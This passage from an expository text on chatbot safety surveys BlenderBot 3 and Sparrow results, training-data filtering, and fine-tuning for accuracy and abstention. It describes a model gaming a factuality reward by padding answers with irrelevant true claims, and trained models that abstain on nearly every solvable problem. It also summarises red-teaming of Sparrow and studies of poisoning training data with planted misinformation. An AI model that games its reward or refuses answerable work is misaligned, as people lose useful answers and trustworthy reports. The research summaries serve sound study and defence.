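Search made the answers more current but not more accurate. On questions about recent news, raters judged BlenderBot 3 more up to date than OpenAI's InstructGPT in 82% of comparisons, but more truthful in only 51%. BlenderBot 3 often copied from search results, which could be wrong or old. InstructGPT was more likely to reply that it hadn't heard of the subject, which avoided a false statement.

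Meta opened a public demonstration of a chatbot to adults in the United States on 5 August, and within days users had published alarming replies. Bloomberg's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that, in a conversation with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, the chatbot described Donald Trump as the current president and added that this would never change. It also called the idea of Jewish control over the economy "not implausible". In other conversations it approved of President Biden or supported Bernie Sanders. Fortune (2022) reported that it claimed to be a Christian and asked someone for offensive jokes.

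Meyer (2022) reported that Meta defended its decision to hold the demonstration. An update from Meta AI (2022) called the offensive replies "painful to see" but put them at 0.11% of responses, based on user feedback covering 260,000 messages, which works out to nearly 300 messages. The true number may well have been higher, because the count included only replies that users found offensive and reported.

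Some users were also testing the chatbot's limits. Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers review conversations with a smaller version. The crowdworkers marked 31% of the users' messages as bad, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. They put none of the chatbot's bad messages in that category.

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

DeepMind's Sparrow, from September 2022, replaced the single idea of safety with 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have religious beliefs. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked each participant to try to make the model break one particular rule. Raters agreed more about whether a reply broke a specific rule (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was harmful in general (0.37).

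The researchers used these judgements to train a model to estimate the chance that Sparrow had broken each rule. A second model predicted which reply people would prefer. The researchers then fine-tuned Sparrow by rewarding it according to both scores. For each answer, Sparrow also generated eight candidates, four without search results and four with them, and the software chose the one with the best combined score.

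That score multiplies a preference term by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. With 23 rules, a reply that has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the rest has a mean of 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. Breaking a rule therefore lowers its score by only about 18%, and a reply with a high preference term could still win. LaMDA was stricter in this respect, because it rejected any candidate that fell below its threshold, however appealing the candidate was.

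Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61% for a version that always searched but had no fine-tuning. Because a supported answer can still be false, the researchers also fact-checked a small set of ordinary conversations themselves and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

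Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because its search could return web pages, including forums, that supported a stereotype. They had also collected less data on these rules, to spare the raters distress.

Reward training made one form of bias worse. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, where the right answer was "I don't know", the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. A score of 0 is balanced, and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model answering "I don't know" less often.

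### What later chatbots kept

Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 still learn from human judgements, use search engines and calculators, and often link to their sources. Many also have a separate classifier that checks draft replies. Developers still write rules for replies, but now often use a model rather than a person to judge whether a reply follows them.

Generating a batch of candidates for every reply has become much less common. Glaese and colleagues point out that ranking candidates adds computation to every answer, whereas reward training takes a lot of computation once and then adds none per answer. Developers now rely mainly on training to make the first draft good.

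LaMDA wrote a draft from memory and then looked for evidence. A current chatbot usually searches before it answers, as Meta's 2021 system did. It also requests a particular tool, whereas LaMDA sent the same query to all of its tools.

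## Filtering the training text

Google's work on LaMDA mostly corrected a model that had already learned from its training text. Developers can also change that text before pretraining starts. They choose which collections to use, delete pages that fail some test, and rewrite or label some of the rest. Filtering can make hateful output rarer, but it has drawbacks and does much less to reduce falsehoods.

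### Choosing the sources

The simplest method is to use only sources that people already trust. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no further filter, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveyed 55 technical reports. Another method is to let readers choose the pages. OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's training text, consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

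For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the text at a time. Leaving out books reduced toxic output by 6.2% but also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%. Books contain well-edited prose along with a lot of swearing and sex. Leaving out Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%. Leaving out Common Crawl lowered question-answering scores the most, by 4.8%, so a capable model is hard to train without web text.

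### Word blocklists and the C4 corpus

The best-studied blocklist is the one Google used for C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which it made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. After removing very short pages and pages not in English, the software deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes slurs but also "sex". A blocklist takes very little computing power to run and anyone can inspect it, but it removes pages regardless of how they use the listed words.

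For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The list removed about 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but about 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the pages that remained. This is probably partly because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

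Only 31% of the deleted pages belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

The list also deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because they come from a statistical model trained on tweets. African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. The 42% deletion rate implies that its share was about 0.11% before the blocklist, so the list worsened an existing shortage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all.

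### Quality and toxicity classifiers

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish trusted text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the trusted text, and developers drop pages that score below a threshold. With a toxicity classifier, they instead drop the pages that score highest.

Longpre and colleagues applied both to a version of C4 without the blocklist, using Perspective API for toxicity. They then fine-tuned each model on question answering and compared it with a model trained on the full text.

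| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mild | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, stricter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Toxicity, scores above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, scores above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, scores above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +1.7% |

A quality filter that removed about as much text as the toxicity filter improved scores, so losing text can't fully explain why toxicity filtering lowered them. At a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity filter removed 24% of the text, several times the share of hateful pages that any audit of Common Crawl has found. Most of the deleted text must therefore have been something else, such as swearing.

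Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output, but it also left models worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. Models recognised toxic text best when trained without the *least* toxic pages. The loss in recognition may be modest, since leaving out books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by only 1.3%. Quality filters improved recognition but increased toxic output.

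The type of filter also affects which people's names are removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of real people in samples of Common Crawl. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter modelled on GPT-2's training text removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and a larger share, 44.6%, of those of Western men.

### Filtering by likelihood

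In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tried using a language model's predictions to filter training text. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text. They wrote short "trigger phrases", such as a white supremacist slogan, and appended each one to the opening of every page. The model then calculated how likely the phrase was to follow that opening. If a racist slogan is a likely continuation, the page probably expresses similar views, so the software removes it.

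Eleven employees checked a sample and judged 9.43% of the pages marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of the rest. But 83% of the pages marked for removal were harmless, and another 6% reported on hateful views or argued against them. These last errors are predictable, since a page rebutting a slogan has much the same subject as a page promoting it.

The researchers chose a threshold that removed only 3.7% of the text. Smaller models trained on what remained produced less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a blocklist alone. On two standard tests of word prediction, they did slightly worse than the models trained on unfiltered text but better than those trained on text filtered with the blocklist alone.

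The method needs a large model already trained on the unfiltered text, because models with 355 million parameters or fewer didn't rank pages reliably. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, so the filter protected some groups less than others.

Filters can now remove parts of a page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this by removing medical knowledge from models. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as deleting whole documents did, and it did less harm to other abilities. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. Hateful text may be harder to remove this way, because much of it uses ordinary words, while medicine has its own vocabulary.

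### Rewriting and labelling

Deleting abusive text also removes information, so some developers keep the subject and rewrite the text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. In one example, a bare archive page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

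They also kept some harmful text and inserted a warning token at about 5% of positions in it. When the finished model writes, the software checks how likely that token is to come next after each possible continuation, and discards the half where it is most likely.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on successively richer mixtures, then fine-tuned the models for safety, and then again on harmless mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

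| Training text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens added | about 8% |

Deleting every risky page made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it, though a smaller and less varied training set could also explain the result. All versions had near-zero rates straight after safety fine-tuning, and differences appeared only once the subsequent mathematics training had weakened its effect. Changing the pretraining text therefore made the safety fine-tuning more durable. Using the warning token only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

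These requests covered hacking, fraud and many other harms, so the results are only indirect evidence about hateful content. Timing may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from adding such material at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25% of each model's training text.

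The researchers reason that a network has to represent more ideas than it has dimensions, so rare ideas share space with unrelated ones. If toxic text is rare in the training data, suppressing toxicity also disturbs whatever shares its space. More examples should give toxicity a more distinct representation, which would be easier to suppress. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxicity more accurately when the models' training data included 4chan posts.

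The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, of what the models wrote when given openings from the RealToxicityPrompts test by Gehman and colleagues.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
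|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was much more toxic at first than the one trained without them, but it ended up less toxic after every treatment for reducing toxicity. In most of the tests, the best results came from making 4chan posts about 10% of the training text.

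The case for steering is weaker than it looks in the table, because strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the 4chan model than in the other model. At matched levels of damage, the two models scored about the same on these openings, although the 4chan model did far better on ToxiGen, a test about minority groups. The result for preferred answers is more persuasive because it came with little of this damage and is closer to how developers train chatbots.

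Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method, in which developers label each text with its toxicity score during pretraining and later ask the model for text with a score of zero. This reduced toxicity from 41 to 22 on ToxiGen, but only from 31 to 28 on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Deleting or labelling

A clear advantage of deletion is that its effect on the base model doesn't depend on anything done later, whereas the other approaches rely on fine-tuning, steering or software that detects a warning token. A company can make sure these are in place if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's parameters. In the experiment with 4chan posts, the unprotected model was more toxic. Even the effect of deletion isn't permanent, since a later developer can fine-tune the model on abusive text. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that in image generators even fine-tuning on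 safe data eroded the benefit of filtering.

How much hateful text to filter out also depends on the chatbot's job. A tool that helps moderators find abuse has to recognise it, so its builders have a reason to keep hateful text and label it. A tourist office's chatbot has much less need to recognise abuse.

The classifiers' biases also affect labelling. If a classifier wrongly flags a page about gay couples, labelling keeps the page where deletion would remove it, but software that avoids the warning token may then avoid the subject. Labelling is therefore better than deletion only if the labels are reasonably accurate for text by and about minorities.

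The existing experiments don't settle the matter. Maini and colleagues compared deletion with labelling, but they measured responses to harmful requests in general. Li and colleagues did measure toxicity, but they added 4chan posts to text that already lacked most abuse. Both studies used models far smaller than today's chatbots. Rathi and Radford found that developers could still train a model to behave well on medical questions after removing medical text, which casts doubt on the idea that a model needs much text about a subject before it can learn to handle it.

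A decisive test would compare four versions of the same web text: one untouched, one with hateful pages deleted, one with them labelled, and one with them rewritten. Researchers would train large models on each version and give them all the same fine-tuning, followed by a second, unrelated round like one a customer might add. They would then measure how much hateful text the models produce, how well they recognise hate, and how well they answer people who write in minority dialects. If deletion matched labelling on recognising hate and answering these people, deletion would be the better choice because it is simpler.

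### Why filtering does less for falsehoods

A page's wording rarely reveals that a claim is false, and a classifier that reads only the page has nothing to check the claim against. A system that looked up every claim would have to do billions of lookups, choose between sources that disagree, and work out when each statement was true. Many claims also appear only once on the web, so there may be no second source.

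A language model used to check training text may be worst at catching popular myths, which do the most damage to that text. In an exploratory analysis, *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to classify a statement as false the more frequent they estimated it to be. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a base model makes errors after learning from clean text, so even a perfect checker would not prevent those errors.

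Developers can filter training text by its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model whose makers filtered out Russian state propaganda by website and by topic. They cite the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach readers. Filtering by source is practical because a short list of sites can cover many pages, but it removes true statements on those sites and misses false ones on other sites.

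Filtering matters most in languages with little text online. One multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A single publisher can supply much of such a small collection. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. State media also influence commercial chatbots. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), chatbots' answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English.

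### Planted and repeated misinformation

A small amount of false text can change a model's answers. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced one token in every 100,000 of a well-known training collection with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more medical errors but scored as well as before on standard medical benchmarks. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts at 4.8%, which is modest, but a developer who relied on benchmarks would miss it.

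Ordinary filters only partly protect against planted text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated outsiders adding text to other people's web pages. They estimated that only about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training text, mostly because few pages accept such additions and filters drop many of the pages that do. But the filters removed planted text no more reliably than genuine comments of the same kind, and very small amounts were enough to shift small models' preferences between rival companies.

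Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations then reduced the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in one ten times larger. Rewriting was less useful than it is for hateful text, since about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A rewriting model changes the tone of a page but is meant to preserve its content, which here includes the planted claims.

Correcting a falsehood later doesn't necessarily undo its consequences. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), training on true statements restored the right answer to a factual question but did not reverse the decisions that models had based on the false one. The researchers also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson even when the researchers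 left the number at 24 instead of inflating it. A filter that checked only the number would have passed those posts.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes labelling falsehoods, as others have labelled abuse. It suggests making 5–10% of the fine-tuning text false claims that fact-checkers have examined, each marked as false and paired with a correction. This can work only for claims that somebody has already checked.

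### Signs that a filter has gone wrong

The most direct check is to have people read a sample of what the filter removed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that four common filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the problem for typical pages, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The annotators also agreed with each other only moderately. Still, a developer should change the filter if readers want to keep most of the text it deleted.

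Large differences in removal rates between groups are another warning sign. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while two toxicity classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. When filters disagree that much, the word list is probably at fault, but someone should read the sentences before deciding.

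People also need to read what the filter kept. In the same study, 2,948 sentences that another model classed as toxic or demeaning had passed all four filters. A filter can delete too much and still miss toxic text, and adjusting its threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

Some problems with a filter appear only after training. To find them, the developer can train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and give them the same fine-tuning. The filter has done more harm than the developer could tell from its removal statistics if the filtered model is worse at recognising hate, does worse on questions in a minority dialect, or complies with more harmful requests after further training on harmless data.

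### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to run these checks. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filters for harmful text in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. They found that descriptions had become vaguer over time. Google's report on its open Gemma models mentioned word rules and classifiers for harmful text in a short paragraph, with too little detail to reproduce them.

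The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and sensitive personal data. It lists detection of individual harms as future work, so a builder can't assume that the text was filtered specifically for hate. Removing duplicates reduces the repetition of identical pages, but the same myth can still appear many times in different words.

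Graf and colleagues could measure what gets through because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the filters behind its Olmo models. Publishing a filter also lets people who want to plant text test it against the filter first, but if a company keeps its filter private, nobody outside can find out whose writing it deletes. Maini and colleagues propose a compromise, a standard "report card" for each collection of text that shows how its pages score for safety and how often they contain different kinds of harmful phrases. A builder choosing a base model would also need to know how often the filter removes pages written in each dialect and pages that mention each group.

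## Training a chatbot to be accurate and to admit what it does not know

Filtering the training text leaves most falsehoods in place, so builders also try to reduce them with fine-tuning. Training a model on correct answers to questions it gets wrong can teach it new facts, but the model then tends to start making mistakes about facts it used to get right.

### Why teaching new facts can backfire

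Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly drawn ones. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

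The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping training after five to ten passes through the examples did little harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. After 50 passes it had learned them all. At that point, a model trained only on unknown facts got 25.8% of the test questions right, down from 37.5% at the earlier stopping point. On facts that the base model had always got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training only on such well-known facts did almost no harm at either point. Training on facts that the base model got right some of the time gave better results, with 43.6% of test answers right compared with 40.5% for the well-known facts.

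Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers about facts it already knew. This seems to happen mostly because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. In a test with invented facts, learning that a made-up city called "Bergadena" is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model could learn a million such facts and make almost no new errors. A common explanation was that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess, but a general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases.

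The older explanation may still hold for questions the model could never answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers alone. The model had abstained on about 15% of the test questions before this training, and it abstained on none afterward. Interference between facts wouldn't obviously cause this change, but training on thousands of examples that all contain an answer would.

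Kaplan and colleagues also tried two ways to limit the forgetting. In self-distillation, the developer keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalizes the new model when its probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. The other method updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. It protected old facts equally well, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Both methods also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers used only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

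The tourist office has little reason to put opening times into its fine-tuning data, because its software can fetch them from a page. The office can then focus fine-tuning on how the chatbot should reply.

### Matching the examples to what the model knows

If new facts are the problem, the developer can choose example answers that contain none. One method, R-Tuning, replaces the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the fact. Wei and colleagues tested a version that draws 256 answers from the model for each training question, substitutes "I don't know" if all 256 are wrong, and then fine-tunes the model as usual. Another method, FLAME, trains the model on its own answers to factual requests, because human-written answers are likely to include facts the model doesn't have.

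R-Tuning can teach a model to say "I don't know" better than it teaches the model to judge when to say it. Wei and colleagues tested a tuned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the subject of its training. The model had previously solved 83% of the problems, but now it replied "I don't know" to 91.3% and solved 2.4%.

### Ranking answers by their claims

A long answer can be partly right and partly wrong, so a single label of right or wrong doesn't fit it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and has a language model judge whether the results support it. To build training pairs, they generated ten answers to each question and picked the two that differed most in the share of supported claims. They dropped the question if that gap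 was under ten percentage points or if one answer was more than about 10% longer than the other.

The rule about length matters because the most accurate of ten answers is often the shortest. Without it, the model learns to write less.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, then computes a penalty for each pair:

penalty = −ln σ(β(b − w))

Here b is how much the log-probability of the better answer has risen since training began, and w is the same for the worse answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The penalty shrinks as b increases relative to w.

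These pairs are fixed before training starts, while the model keeps changing. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and the software scores each one. They had to speed up VeriScore from two minutes per answer to under five seconds. Their reward was:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have support. B is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

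Each term is meant to stop the model from gaming the score. On the first term, an answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 8/11, or about 0.73, while ten safe, vague claims score 10/11, or 0.91. The second term therefore rewards detail, but it rewards useless detail as much as useful detail. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then adding a long series of true statements about immigration law. The comparison with the original model's answer is meant to catch this.

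With all three terms, the share of supported claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six test sets, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%.

That result has not held up well elsewhere. Amatya, Setty and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five factuality methods, including this one and FLAME, and tested them all the same way (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026). With two exceptions, no method significantly beat the untrained model on any of four test sets. After training with the reward from Chen and colleagues, 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. When the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims, the precision of every method that writes long answers fell by 4 to 15 points.

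Their run of this method used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so it doesn't refute the original result. In a separate comparison, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Only Say What You Know* that a VeriScore reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's factuality score from 61.5 to 68.0 but slightly lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models. The benefit will probably depend on the starting model, and builders can check for padding by reading a sample of the answers.

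### Rewarding "I don't know"

For short questions with a known answer, the reward can work like a test that deducts points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The average score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at a 60% chance and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at an 80% chance.

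The model can learn when to abstain without doing this sum. In GRPO, the most common training method in these experiments, the software draws a group of replies to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. Replies with a positive result become more likely. For example, ten replies to the 60% question might include five abstentions, three right answers and two wrong ones. The rewards add up to −3, so the average is −0.3. After the subtraction, each abstention scores +0.3, each right answer +1.3 and each wrong answer −2.7. The five answers now average −0.3, so training moves the model towards abstaining. On the 80% question, four of the five answers would be right. Answers would then average +0.1 and abstentions −0.1, so training would move the model towards answering.

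Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way with a penalty of 1 instead of 3, which puts the break-even point at 50%. They trained it on some questions from CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested it on others. The table shows the results without retrieval, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
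| Correct answers as examples | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The last two rows directly test Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring, which had lacked such a test. They differ only in whether abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. When it doesn't, the model stops abstaining and more than half of its answers are wrong. Scoring abstention higher lowers accuracy by about four points, but the model makes less than a third as many errors.

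The skill partly carried over to CRAG and three other test sets, where wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. On GSM8K, the model abstained on just 2.7% of the problems and solved slightly more than before, so it avoided R-Tuning's collapse.

Other researchers have had more trouble teaching models when to abstain. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above the average in such a group, so the model may learn to abstain on everything before it has found the answers it could give. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the replies no longer differ and learning stops. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter Granite model trained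 with a bonus of 0.3 for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions abstained every time. The same bonus worked reasonably well for the larger Qwen-3-4B, which abstained on 41% of the questions and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the models hardly ever wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so training had little to reinforce.

### Letting the user set the threshold

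A fixed penalty for wrong answers builds one attitude to risk into the model, but a question about drug doses calls for more caution than a quiz. An earlier group tried to train a model to follow a target stated in the prompt, such as "answer only if at least 90% sure", but the model ignored the number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way standard GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group's replies are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong replies end up with −1 and the abstentions with +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The division removes the size of the penalty, which carried the information about the target.

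The researchers left out the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep them from dominating training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions answered fell from about 81% to 51%, and the accuracy of those answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

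So the model responds to the target but doesn't always meet it. A larger, 30-billion-parameter version met every target up to 90% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy averaged 37 points below the target. Working through a mathematics problem probably gives the model some sign of whether the solution is going well, while recalling a date gives it very little.

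### Training a separate judge of the answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. Their second component was a small add-on to the model, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to trivia questions, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the chance that an answer was right. The system showed an answer only if that estimate passed a threshold of either 65% or 85%.

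The table averages the share of questions answered across the two thresholds and pools the errors. The reward-trained model is the best of four versions. NQ-Open, the second test set, contains questions that people typed into Google.

| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
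| Reward training | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter on the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered 50% more questions than the confidence filter and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, it showed fewer than one answer in ten, and 43% of those were wrong. A system that never answered would have scored better under the researchers' scoring rule. The researchers hadn't adjusted the selector to NQ-Open's questions, and a builder who fits a selector to last year's visitor questions could have the same problem when the questions change.

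The comparison is a little unfair to reward training, because each run used only 504 questions. The reported error rates are also overstated, because the software accepted only answers that matched a reference list. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong.

### Why reasoning models hallucinated more in 2025

OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1. On PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people, the rates were 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1. o3 also gave more right answers than o1, and OpenAI explained both results by saying that o3 made more claims overall. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in long answers from open models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models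 without reasoning training.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them mostly on mathematics and programming problems and reward them for a correct final answer. Every training problem has a solution, so a model never gets a reward for answering "I don't know."

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how ordinary reasoning training affects whether models abstain. They used another model to make competition mathematics problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. One altered problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive integers but no longer gives the start of the list. A model that had been through the training assumed a list that fitted and answered 37. After training, four small models abstained on 2% or less of the unsolvable problems.

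The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Abstention on unsolvable problems rose to between 73% and 90% in three of the models but barely changed in the fourth, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The training also increased abstention on factual questions that have no answer, from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B. That model got worse at hard problems, with its score on a 2023 competition falling from 55% to 47%, though it lost only two points on GSM8K. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so the results don't show how often the model would now decline an answerable factual question.

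Training can also reward the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes checking each sentence of the reasoning against evidence and adding the average score to the reward for the final answer.
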